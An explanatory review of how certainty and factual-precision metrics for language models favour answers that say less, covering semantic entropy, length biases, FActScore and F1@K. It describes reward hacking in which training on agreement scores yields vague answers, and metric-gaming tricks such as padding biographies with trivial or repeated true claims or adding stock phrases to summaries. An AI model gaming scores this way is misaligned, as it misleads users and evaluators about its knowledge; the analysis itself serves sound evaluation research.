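# The Trade-off Between Specificity and Measured Certainty in Generated Text

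## Why an answer that says less scores as more certain

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution. Their false statements are as fluent as their true ones, so the wording of an answer is a poor guide to whether a reader should trust it. Researchers have therefore developed measures of certainty, which they compute from a model's outputs or probabilities and interpret as the model's confidence. For many of these measures, researchers ask the model the same question several times and score how far its answers agree.

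Agreement among a model's answers depends on how specific they are as well as on what the model has learned. A claim is more specific the more possibilities it rules out, so "born on 22 March 1958" is more specific than "born in 1958". Ten answers that name only a year are more likely to agree than ten that name a day. A model that gives the year instead of the full date can therefore raise its measured certainty without having learned anything more about the person.

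### How agreement becomes a score

Answers to one question vary because the software draws each token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. Each complete answer is a sample. Here, self-consistency means the degree to which several samples from one model for one prompt agree. The name comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which uses it for a procedure that samples a diverse set of written-out reasoning paths and keeps the most common final answer. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) gives the example of generating twenty reasoning chains for one mathematics problem and taking a majority vote. The rationale is that if a problem has a unique correct answer, different valid routes should converge on it.

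This rationale suits arithmetic unusually well because nearly all arithmetic answers come at one level of detail. Someone adding 8 and 9 would normally answer "17" rather than "an odd number". A question about a person's birth has correct answers at many levels of detail, and the rationale provides no basis for choosing among them.

Free text also brings a problem of wording, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with one meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by sorting the samples into groups of equal meaning before measuring their spread. Two answers share a group only if each entails the other, that is, if each logically implies the other in the context of the question. A second model makes that judgment. It performs natural language inference, the task of labelling a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral,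 and the pair passes only if both directions come out as entailment. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the resulting groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

The sum runs over the groups, and p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. The entropy is zero when every answer falls in one group and grows as the answers spread over more groups. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Counting the three strings separately gives an entropy of 0.94 in natural-logarithm units, and grouping the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33.

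Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, extended the method and added a discrete version for models that do not expose their probabilities. In that version p(c) is simply the share of samples in the group. The score carries real information about errors. Over 30 combinations of task and model it reached an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

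Long answers to the same prompt can cover different subjects. If a model writes the same biography twice, one version may discuss family where the other discusses profession, and comparing whole passages would count this difference as uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues therefore broke each biography into atomic claims, short standalone statements that each carry one piece of information. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. This gives every claim in a long answer its own measure of certainty.

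### The mechanism in three steps

In an invented example, a user asks when a minor novelist was born, and ten sampled answers give 22 March 1958 four times, 19 May 1958 three times, 15 August 1958 twice and 22 March 1957 once. The entropy of these samples, in bits, can be calculated at three levels of detail.

| Level | Groups, with number of samples | Share of largest group | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
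| Day | 22 March 1958 (4), 19 May 1958 (3), 15 August 1958 (2), 22 March 1957 (1) | 0.4 | about 1.85 bits |
| Year | 1958 (9), 1957 (1) | 0.9 | about 0.47 bits |
| Decade | 1950s (10) | 1.0 | 0 bits |

Every row uses the same model and the same samples. Changing only how the samples are read raises the score from weak agreement to perfect certainty.

If claim A implies claim B, then P(A) is at most P(B), because B is true whenever A is. A special case is the conjunction rule, which says that "X and Y" cannot be more probable than X alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found that people's intuitive judgments often break this rule, because a detailed description can seem more representative than a bare one.

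Two accounts of language model output represent claims as sets, with the set for a specific claim contained in the set for a vaguer version of it. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) treats a claim as a constraint on possible worlds, and a less precise claim allows more of them. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) treats an output as the set of all statements that entail it, and the output is correct if the reference answer is in that set. Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, so "Kentucky" is a correct answer to where he was born, and it would still be correct if he had been born on another farm in the state. An empty answer can never be wrong, because every statement entails it.

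When a score counts the samples that imply a claim, a wider claim scores at least as high as a narrower one, because any sample that implies the narrower claim also implies the wider one. Four of the ten samples imply "22 March 1958", nine imply "1958" and ten imply "the 1950s". This ordering holds however well or poorly calibrated the model is. It need not hold when a model states its confidence in words or percentages, and the model may well report less confidence in the wider claim.

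Merging two groups of answers cannot raise entropy. Two groups with shares p and q contribute p log(1/p) + q log(1/q) to the entropy before they are merged, and (p + q) log(1/(p + q)) afterwards. The difference is p log((p + q)/p) + q log((p + q)/q), and neither term can be negative because p + q is at least as large as p and as q. In the birth-date case, the day-level entropy of 1.85 bits is the sum of 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the year and 1.38 bits about the day within the year. Grouping the samples by year removes the 1.38 bits.

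Merging two answers lowers entropy by the same arithmetic whether or not they mean the same thing. Merging "Paris" with "It's Paris" loses no information, but merging 22 March with 19 May loses the birthday. The formula also doesn't include the number of possible days an answer leaves, which is 365 for "1958" and 3,652 for "the 1950s".

Removing the least confident claim from an answer raises the average confidence of the claims that remain, unless all the claims were equally confident. If n claims average m and the weakest has confidence c, the new average is m + (m − c)/(n − 1). For example, a novelist's date of birth can be split into three claims, with confidence 1.0 for the decade, 0.9 for the year and 0.4 for the day. They average 0.77. Without the day the average is 0.95, and without the year as well it is 1.0. Dropping claims can raise factual precision, the share of a response's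 atomic claims that a checker finds supported, in the same way.

Some scores depend on whether the whole answer is right, and these favour short answers even more strongly than scores that average over claims. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 0.9 probability of being true, the probability that all ten are true is only 0.35. Cutting one claim raises that probability to 0.39, though the average stays at 0.9. A writer can therefore raise an all-or-nothing score by cutting any claim that isn't certain, not only the weak claims that lower an average.

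### Fewer claims, coarser claims and hedging

An answer can say less by omitting claims, coarsening them or hedging them, and these affect a score differently. A biography that omits claims might give the novelist's profession but not the birth date. Coarsening replaces a claim with a less specific one that follows from it, such as the birth year instead of the full date. Hedging adds a word such as "probably", which lowers the stated commitment without changing the claim.

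Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *Granuscore*, separate the number of details from their level. "The skateboarder won the competition" gains a detail if it continues "and set a new record", though "skateboarder" is no finer than before. Replacing "Tony Hawk" by "a skateboarder" and then by "a sportsman" coarsens the reference while the number of facts stays constant. The difference matters most for short answers. As Jiang and colleagues point out, removing claims works for long texts and fails when the answer is a single fact, where the only thing left to remove is the answer. (They use "hedging" for the coarser answer itself, a wider sense than the one used here.)

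Hedging raises agreement least. A score that compares only the dates gives "probably 22 March 1958" the same 0.4 as the bare date. Hedging can also leave the reader unsure what is in doubt. Ellinger and Groh (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* that "probably" in front of a full date does not show whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year. In their example, sampled birth dates for Albert Einstein disagree on the day and month but share the year 1879. Picking one date would assert details that the samples do not support, and declining to answer would discard the year they agree on, so "1879" is the better answer. Because a coarser answer is sometimes the right response to doubt, it is not enough to object that certainty scores favour coarse answers.

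### When coarser answers lower the score

Coarsening can also raise entropy if it shortens only some of the samples that give the same date. In the example of the ten birth dates, suppose one of the four samples of "22 March 1958" instead reads "1958". It fails the two-way test with the other three, because the full date implies the year but not the reverse, so it forms its own group. The groups now hold three, three, two, one and one, and the entropy rises from 1.85 to about 2.17 bits, although no new contradiction has appeared. Coarsening more of the samples lowers the entropy again. If all seven samples of 22 March and 19 May 1958 read "1958", the groups hold seven, two and one, and the entropy is about 1.16 bits. If all ten samples give only the year, it is 0.47 bits.

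In natural language inference, a sentence that is more specific than its premise is classed as neutral, because it adds information that the premise does not guarantee (*Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, 2026). Farquhar and colleagues report a case from their experiments. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in another. Their method put the two dates in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a likely confabulation, their term for a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

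Some splitting occurs simply because the classifier errs. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, compared 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one answer was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a sentence naming Paris as the French capital. The answers in each pair imply each other once the question is known, yet the entailment classifiers gave them a mean similarity of only 0.29. The team trained a replacement on the assumption that all correct answers to a question are equivalent, whatever their length. Its best variant reached a mean AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest existing method.

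Looser grouping fixes the Paris case, but dates are harder. "1958" is compatible with both 22 March 1958 and 19 May 1958, which contradict each other, so no consistent grouping can put the year with both dates while keeping the dates apart. Suppose implication in one direction were enough to group two answers, and the software compared each new answer with the first member of each existing group, as Farquhar and colleagues do. If the lone "1958" came first, all the other 1958 dates would join it and the entropy would be 0.47 bits. If it came last, it could join the three samples of 22 March, and the entropy of the same ten answers would be 1.85 bits. A strict test penalises a model for varying its level of detail, while a loose one can count a vague answer as agreeing with answers that contradict each other. Under either test, the reliable way for a model to get a low entropy is to give coarse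 answers every time.

### Agreement is not truth

If the novelist was born in 1961, the answer "the 1950s" is false despite its measured certainty of 1.0. The inequality P(A) ≤ P(B) guarantees only that the coarser claim is at least as likely to be true as the finer one, and does not establish how likely either is.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied cases in which a model repeats one false answer. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's default answer was wrong and fifteen samples all matched its meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, against 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. This drop is almost true by definition, since the researchers selected errors on which the samples agree. More tellingly, across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became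 much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so.

Results are similar on questions about popular misconceptions, even without such selection. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite well-known false answers, and measured AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.60 on four models of up to 7 billion parameters. They attribute this to models confidently giving wrong answers, so any signal taken from the outputs reflects the model's belief rather than whether that belief is correct. Farquhar and colleagues had described the same limit in their own method, which they offered as a way to detect arbitrary errors, not to guarantee factuality.

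### Selection and reward

The trade-off begins to matter when developers act on the score, which they do in two main ways. In *selection*, they choose or assemble an output from several samples without changing the model, as in a majority vote. They can also use the score as a *reward*, which means training the model to raise it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares each sampled response with the average of its group.

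Selecting among finished samples can favor a vague answer only if the model already produces one, but training can make vague answers more common. If vague answers get a higher reward, the model learns to produce more of them. Its samples then agree more, which raises the reward again even though the model's knowledge has not improved. If the designers wanted reliable answers and got uninformative ones, this is reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way they did not intend.

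The agreement score does not show whether choosing or rewarding certainty removes information that the user wanted, because it is 0.9 in each of the following cases. If the novelist was born on 19 May 1958, replacing the most frequent date with "1958" turns a false answer into a true one. If the birthday was 22 March, the same change deletes a correct detail, which matters to a reader compiling a calendar of birthdays but hardly at all to one who wants to know the writer's generation.

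## How response length moves uncertainty scores

Most research on bias in certainty scores examines the length of answers, because length is easier to measure than specificity. Ellinger and colleagues found that longer sentences tend to be more specific in tweets, film reviews, Yelp reviews and news articles, with the steepest trend in tweets and the weakest in news. Shorter answers look more certain under some scores, as we would generally expect if saying less makes an answer look more certain, but longer answers look more certain under others.

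### Why the formulas disagree

A language model assigns a probability to a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_L | y₁, …, y_{L−1})

Here L is the number of tokens. Every factor is below 1, so each added token lowers the product, just as each added claim lowers the probability that the whole answer is true. Many researchers use −log p(y) as an uncertainty score, and this score rises with each token even when the model gives that token a probability close to 1.

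Perplexity is meant to correct for length by averaging over tokens. It equals exp(−(1/L) log p(y)), which is 1 when the model gives every token a probability of 1. Mean token entropy instead averages the entropy of the model's distribution over possible next tokens at each position. Both averages fall when an answer contains many predictable tokens. Suppose a model answers a question about a birth year with the single token "1958", to which it gives a probability of 0.5. The perplexity is 2. If the model instead writes a full sentence, with nine other tokens at 0.98 each, the sequence probability drops to 0.42 and the perplexity to 1.09. Sequence probability now indicates less confidence and perplexity indicates much more, although the model still gives the year a probability of 0.5.

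Both trends appear in real outputs. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) regressed several uncertainty scores on answer length. In all 24 combinations of translation dataset and model, uncertainty based on sequence probability rose with length, while perplexity and mean token entropy fell. For Llama 3.1 8B on one German-to-English dataset, the slopes on a normalized scale were 0.45 for sequence probability, −0.08 for perplexity and −0.11 for mean token entropy. On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, the trend was stronger for perplexity and mean token entropy (−0.26 and −0.28) than for sequence probability (0.14).

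Another score, based on agreement, compares the wording of several sampled answers. In translation, the uncertainty it measured changed little with length, with slopes between −0.16 and 0.09. On grade-school mathematics problems, it rose with length, with slopes of 0.22 and 0.28 for the two models tested. But accuracy also fell with length on these problems, so at least part of the rise is probably due to harder questions getting longer answers.

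### When the marking shares the bias

Researchers usually judge an uncertainty score by its AUROC, which measures how well the score separates correct answers from wrong ones. This requires marking each answer right or wrong, and Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that automatic marking can itself be biased by length. ROUGE-L F1, a common measure, is based on the longest sequence of words an answer shares with a reference, and extra words lower the result. If the reference is "1958", the answer "He was born in 1958" gets 0.33 and "He was born on 22 March 1958" gets 0.25. At a pass mark of 0.5, which Kuhn and colleagues used for semantic entropy, both correct answers count as wrong. A score that assigns more uncertainty to longer answers then appears to have detected two errors.

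Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four question-answering datasets and four models, and changed only the method of marking. The ranking of the methods changed with it. They included two baselines that ignore the model's probabilities altogether and use the number of tokens or characters as the uncertainty. These baselines were competitive when the marking relied on word overlap or on similarity between embeddings (numerical representations of text), but they came last when another language model judged correctness. Several of the real methods had significant Spearman correlations with length, some positive and some negative. (A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, here of the same answers by uncertainty and by length.)

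The team also proved that marking errors unrelated to the uncertainty score pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but generally leave the order of methods intact, while errors can favour one method over another if both they and the score depend on length. Four human annotators marked each of 450 answers, and the language model judges agreed with them best. All the models were told to answer in one brief sentence, so the bias doesn't require long answers.

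### Taking length out of the score

Vashurin and colleagues remove the length trend by fitting a line, û = α × length + β, that predicts the uncertainty score u from length, then keeping the residual, u − û. An answer now counts as uncertain if its score is high for its length. For summaries and mathematics, where quality varies with length, they fit a second line that predicts quality and subtract that prediction as well. This puts back the part of the length trend that quality explains.

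They tested the correction on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and also on EuroLLM 9B for translation. They measured its effect with the prediction-rejection ratio, which tracks how much average quality improves as a user discards the most uncertain outputs. The ratio is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for always discarding the worst output first. In translation, the correction raised the ratio for sequence probability by an average of 0.09 when the automatic grader was COMET and 0.18 when it was MetricX. The ratio for perplexity rose by 0.05 with COMET and 0.02 with MetricX, and the ratio for the agreement score barely rose. In mathematics, the ratio rose by 0.09 for perplexity but did not improve for sequence probability. On summaries, it rose by no more than 0.03 for any score.

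For translation, the method assumes that quality does not depend on length. This is only roughly true in the team's own data, where 45 of the 72 regressions of translation quality on length have p-values below 0.05, though no slope is larger than 0.18 in either direction. The graders may also be biased. *Penalizing Length* (2025) tested three sizes of a MetricX model and found a slight average preference for shorter translations, with larger biases in both directions for particular languages. The bigger versions were not reliably better.

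A more basic problem is that a correction for length treats padding and detail the same way. It adjusts the score by the same amount for ten words that repeat the question as for ten words that add a date and a place.

In *UMAS*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) controlled for length differently, by comparing answers only with others of similar length. They studied teams of language model agents that discuss a question over several rounds, in 20 combinations of model, team design and benchmark. Within each combination, they sorted the answers into four groups by length, calculated the AUROC inside each group, and took a weighted average. The table gives AUROC in percent, so guessing scores 50. The last row is the researchers' own score, which combines sequence probabilities from the whole discussion.

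| Uncertainty score | All answers | Within length groups |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 66.28 | 56.04 |
| Sequence probability | 62.09 | 58.42 |
| Perplexity | 55.96 | 57.91 |
| UMAS | 74.47 | 69.26 |

Token count identified wrong answers better than sequence probability did, except when the answers compared were of similar length. Adding sequence probability to a length-based prediction raised the AUROC by an average of 1.84 points, and the gain was significant in only 5 of the 20 combinations. When length was controlled for, UMAS lost about five points but kept most of its advantage, so its performance does not come mainly from length.

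Length can still be a useful warning sign, because hard mathematics problems need more steps and produce more errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 for length alone on the MATH-500 problem set. Across the eight models studied, length worked as well in those without special training for reasoning as in those with it. But the signal transferred badly to a benchmark other than the one used to fit it, with the AUROC falling by 0.08 to 0.22 in every model.

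### Why longer answers contain more errors

A drop in confidence with length would be partly justified if longer answers were less accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, 2025) tested this by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. An automatic checker compared each atomic claim with Wikipedia and, where that failed, with Google results. Factual precision, the share of claims the checker found supported, was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

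These declines are small compared with the amount of text added. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography contains about 4.8 times as many supported claims as a 100-word one. A system that always chose the shorter version would gain four points of precision but lose most of the correct information.

Zhao and colleagues then tested three explanations. The first was error propagation, in which one mistake leads to others. They found a weak correlation of about 0.1 between errors in consecutive claims, and no significant correlation between claims farther apart. In a more direct test, they put false details into the opening sentence of each biography and had the model continue. Precision in the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but precision in the rest of the text was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after an unaltered opening.

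The researchers also tested whether the model loses accuracy because it has more preceding text to take into account. They asked for a section on the person's early life, followed by a 200-word section on their career, and scored only the career section. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words changed precision in the second from 92.5% to 92.3%. When the first section covered personal life instead, precision rose slightly.

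The remaining explanation was that the model uses up the facts it can recall reliably and turns to ones it recalls less reliably, which the team calls facts exhaustion. They compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics, and combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher with two topics for every pair tested. For early life and career, it was 88.3% with two topics and 86.0% with one. This fits the explanation well, but the evidence is indirect because nobody observed which facts the model could recall reliably, and all the experiments used one model.

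If facts exhaustion is the main cause, length matters mostly because of what the extra words are about, so removing every length effect from an uncertainty score would remove some real information along with the bias.

### When uncertain models write more

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, describe cases in which an uncertain model writes a longer answer that says less, whereas in the cases covered so far, saying less has gone with higher certainty. They call this verbosity compensation and define it as a response that could be shorter without losing information, given after an instruction to be concise. They tested 14 models on five datasets with reference answers of at most three words, and counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o gave verbose responses to between 15% and 50% of questions, depending on the dataset.

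Verbose answers were usually worse. On average, they contained 12 percentage points less of the reference answer's wording than concise ones, even though a longer response has more chances to include the right words. In the clearest example of the trade-off, a model answered a question about the size of a dataset with "It is very large", which is longer and less specific than the correct answer, 3,029.

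Uncertainty also rose with length in the four models examined, most steeply at around three tokens. For the open models, the score was perplexity, which had fallen with length in translation and summarization. The difference may come from the kind of text. A long translation contains many predictable words, which lower its average uncertainty, while a wordy reply to a request for a few words may mean that no short answer was clearly the most likely. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism, in which an unsure model spreads out its first-token probabilities and may pick a safe word that carries little information. That word often cannot end a sentence, so the model has to keep writing. They base this on a qualitative look at first-token probabilities, not on an intervention.

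The result is weaker evidence about vagueness than about length. The team found five kinds of verbosity: ambiguity, repeating the question, listing several answers, and adding details or formatting. One reply in the "details" category named an American football player and added a running time of 4.24 seconds, which made it more specific. Vague wording might also improve a score based on agreement, because several samples calling a dataset "very large" would agree perfectly, whatever their perplexity.

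Later work also links longer answers to errors in other settings. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), performance fell on five of six tasks as responses grew longer. The researchers suggest that longer replies contain more assumptions, which confuse the model in later turns. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) note that wrong answers from reasoning models also tend to be longer and that many uncertainty scores implicitly rely on this, so they report results with and without a length control. After controlling for length, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found more hedging words in the reasoning behind wrong answers on one task and no significant difference on another. Neither result shows that the models became less specific, because hedging doesn't change a claim's content.

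### Specificity at a fixed length

Only the biography experiments changed length deliberately, by asking for more words. The other studies of length sorted or adjusted answers according to their existing length. None of the studies varied specificity on its own. "Born on 22 March 1958" and "born sometime in the 1950s" both have five words but differ in specificity, while "1958" and "the year was 1958" differ only in length. A direct test would compare many pairs like the first, matched by number of tokens, under each uncertainty score.

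The two-topic experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes fairly close to testing specificity separately from length. They kept the total length at 400 words and varied how deeply the model had to cover each topic. Precision fell as depth increased. But greater depth can mean more facts rather than more specific ones, and precision measures whether claims are supported, not how certain the model appears.

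Ellinger and Groh tested whether a model's confidence in its original answer predicts whether a version trained to adjust its level of detail will give a coarser one. They also ran the analysis with controls for the original answer's length and granularity, to separate confidence from the answer's form. They caution that two answers with similar word counts and granularity scores can still differ in specificity. Their analysis does not measure how much coarsening alone would change an answer's score. A score that counts the samples implying a claim can never be lower for a coarser version of that claim. Coarsening can raise perplexity, however, because perplexity depends on how predictable the wording is, and "22 March 1958" may be more predictable to a model than "sometime in the 1950s".

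## How factual precision can be inflated, and the metrics that correct it

Factual precision is the share of claims that a checker finds supported. It does not depend on how predictable an answer's wording is, but a model can raise it by making claims that are hard to get wrong. Since 2023, researchers have proposed corrections that count the claims, filter them, or compare them with a list of facts that a good answer would include.

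### How FActScore works

Most current measures of factual precision follow a method that Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in *FActScore* (2023). They asked models for biographies, which contain many specific statements, and checked them against Wikipedia. The automatic version has four steps:

1. A language model splits the biography into atomic claims.
2. For each claim, a search tool retrieves related passages from Wikipedia.
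3. A language model reads the passages and answers whether the claim is true or false.
4. The share of claims marked true is the biography's score, and the average over all biographies is the model's score. Prompts that the model declined to answer don't count.

The method scores claims instead of sentences because one sentence often mixes true and false information, as 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did. Human annotators scored InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which searches the web, at 71.5%. For each system, the best automatic version scored within two points of the annotators. The annotators could also mark a claim as irrelevant, which lowered the score as much as a false claim did, while the automatic version checks only whether a claim is true.

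Factual precision counts every claim equally, so "she was a person" counts as much as a date of birth. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score higher by writing fewer facts or by declining to answer more often. One of their examples is an accurate biography of Mary I of England that leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of prompts answered alongside the score.

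Reporting the number of claims and the refusal rate alongside precision can change how models compare. In the results that Min (2023) published with the metric's code, two models with 13 billion parameters had almost the same precision, 47.7% for Alpaca and 46.6% for Vicuna. But Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 51, so Vicuna gave roughly 24 supported claims to Alpaca's 8. Vicuna declined nearly a quarter of the prompts and Alpaca none, but Vicuna still averages about 18 supported claims per prompt if each refusal counts as zero.

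The code also includes a length penalty that the main text of the paper does not describe. If a response has n claims and n is at most a threshold γ (10 by default), the code multiplies its score by exp(1 − γ/n). A response with one claim keeps almost none of its score, one with five claims keeps 37%, one with eight keeps 78%, and one with ten keeps all of it. According to the documentation, ten claims come to about two sentences, so the penalty does not affect even a short paragraph. The count includes every claim, however obvious.

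Published descriptions of the penalty differ. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) prints the exponent as (1 − γ)/n, which would leave a ten-claim response with 41% of its score. Some later users report the claim count instead of applying a penalty. *It's All Training* (2026) does so on the grounds that models making more specific claims face more checks.

### Obvious and repeated claims

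Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could earn a perfect score for factual precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. To test such tricks, they trained Mistral 7B and the much older GPT-2 to write two kinds of bad biography. One contains statements that are true of almost anyone, for example that the footballer Adil Rami exists, can move and has some reputation. The other repeats one easy fact in different words, for example that Rami plays football, is a professional footballer and has a career in football.

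Under FActScore, Mistral's ordinary biographies had a factual precision of 54.0%, compared with 83.0% for biographies made of obvious claims and 78.0% for repetitive ones. GPT-2, which has far less factual knowledge, scored 82.2% with obvious claims but only 35.4% with repetition. The researchers suggest that repetition raises a model's score only if the model has some knowledge about the person to repeat. Under SAFE, which checks claims against Google results instead of Wikipedia, Mistral's obvious and repetitive biographies both scored above 80%.

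The researchers also used the tricks to hide errors. They took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and then added obvious or repetitive sentences at the end. With fewer than ten added sentences, the damaged biographies scored higher than the originals. If S of an answer's n claims are true and a writer adds t more true ones, precision becomes (S + t)/(n + t). Adding 30 true claims to an answer with 10 true claims out of 20 therefore raises its precision from 50% to 80% without removing any of the ten errors.

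These are deliberate attacks, and a model in normal use is unlikely to write that Adil Rami has life. Training can also cause milder repetition, though. In *FactAlign*, Huang and Chen (2024) trained models on a factuality score and found that the models often repeated themselves when the training data included no general-purpose examples. Precision fell in that case, so repetition does not always increase it.

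### Phrases that raise summary scores

Automatic scores for summaries have a related weakness. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six metrics that rate how well a summary agrees with its source document. They tried the phrase "the document discusses", which they chose based on word pairs typical of high-scoring summaries, and a sentence asserting that the summary entails information in the document. Neither contains any fact about the document's subject.

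On four of the six metrics, the phrases alone scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries they replaced. Adding the phrases to the end of a real summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as having a person correct its errors. In an example the researchers chose for its effect, adding a phrase to a sentence about the PlayStation 4's British release date raised its AlignScore from 0.33 to 0.76.

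The models behind these metrics probably learned to associate certain wording with accurate summaries. Dilution by true claims can't explain this effect, because the phrases make no claim about the subject. In another test, which comes closer to dilution, Ramprasad and Wallace added random sentences from the source document to summaries that contained errors. Scores on most of the metrics rose sharply, often as much as when the errors were fixed.

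The most robust metric was asking GPT-4o-mini directly to rate the summary, and the added phrases barely changed its ratings. But the model relied partly on its own knowledge. When the researchers altered source documents to contradict well-known facts, it preferred the summary that matched the real world over the one that matched the document in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the unsupported summary when the documents were unaltered.

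### Scoring the amount of content

Measuring informativeness separately from truth is one way to keep a model from scoring well by saying little. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about popular misconceptions, counts "I have no comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false, so a model that gave this reply to every question would get a perfect truthfulness score. The corrected score multiplies truth by informativeness, meaning whether the answer offers information that helps with the question, so this reply scores 1 × 0 = 0.

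Multiplying a model's average scores for truth and informativeness can give a different result from multiplying the two scores for each answer and then averaging. If 90% of a model's answers are true and 50% are informative, the product of the averages is 0.45, but the share of answers that are both could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.50. Yes-or-no judgments also give no extra credit for detail. If "the 1950s" counts as an informative answer to when someone was born, it scores the same as the exact date.

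Long answers need a measure of quantity. F1@K, which comes from the 2024 work on the LongFact benchmark and its checker SAFE, combines factual precision with a target of K supported claims. In the form that *FactCorrector* (2026) sets out, a response with n claims, S of them supported, has

precision P = S/n

Recall@K = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × Recall@K / (P + Recall@K)

and F1@K is zero if S is zero. With K = 64, the scores of three responses are as follows.

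| Response | Precision | Recall@64 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 supported claims out of 5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 40 supported claims out of 50 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 64 trivial true claims out of 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The metric corrects effectively for short answers. Five claims that are all true score far below fifty that include some errors, although precision alone would rank the five higher. But K specifies only how many claims to count, not which facts they should cover, so any true claim counts towards it.

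The formula also changes which claims are worth making. When S is at most K, it simplifies to F1@K = 2S/(n + K). Adding a claim with probability q of being true then raises the expected score if q is greater than S/(n + K), which is half the current F1@K. For the response with 40 supported claims out of 50, any claim with a probability above 0.35 would raise the expected score, but only one above 0.80 would raise expected precision. Guessing can therefore improve F1@K while S is below K. Once S exceeds K, recall stays at 1 and the score depends only on precision, so dropping doubtful claims improves it.

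Making unsupported claims less specific until they are true raises F1@K whether a response has fewer or more supported claims than the target K. Suppose the response with 40 supported claims does this to its other ten. All 50 claims are now supported, and F1@64 rises from 0.70 to 0.88. The formula does not measure the detail lost from those ten claims.

The score also depends on which claims recall counts. Huang and Chen's printed formula computes recall as n/K, where n includes false claims. Under that formula, with K = 64, adding five false claims to five true ones would raise the score from 0.14 to 0.24. Their reported results fit better with the usual definition, which counts only supported claims. They report a score of 0.62 at K = 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which averaged 52.4 claims with a precision of 89%. These averages give about 0.61 if recall counts only supported claims and 0.66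 if it counts all claims.

### VeriScore and the choice of K

A fixed K such as 64 cannot suit every question, and not everything in an answer is a factual claim. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) addresses both problems. It extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, and ignores advice, opinions and fiction. From GPT-4's responses, it extracted 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 in creative stories. Three human raters compared its lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. Among other things, they complained that SAFE split sentences into overlapping claims, such as that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, and that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums.

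Extracting larger claims avoids some of this double counting, but it makes adding detail riskier. VeriScore treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim and counts it as supported only if the evidence supports every part. A model that leaves out the year and the state still makes one claim, but fewer parts of it could be unsupported. FActScore splits text more finely, so it would be more likely to credit the year and the place separately.

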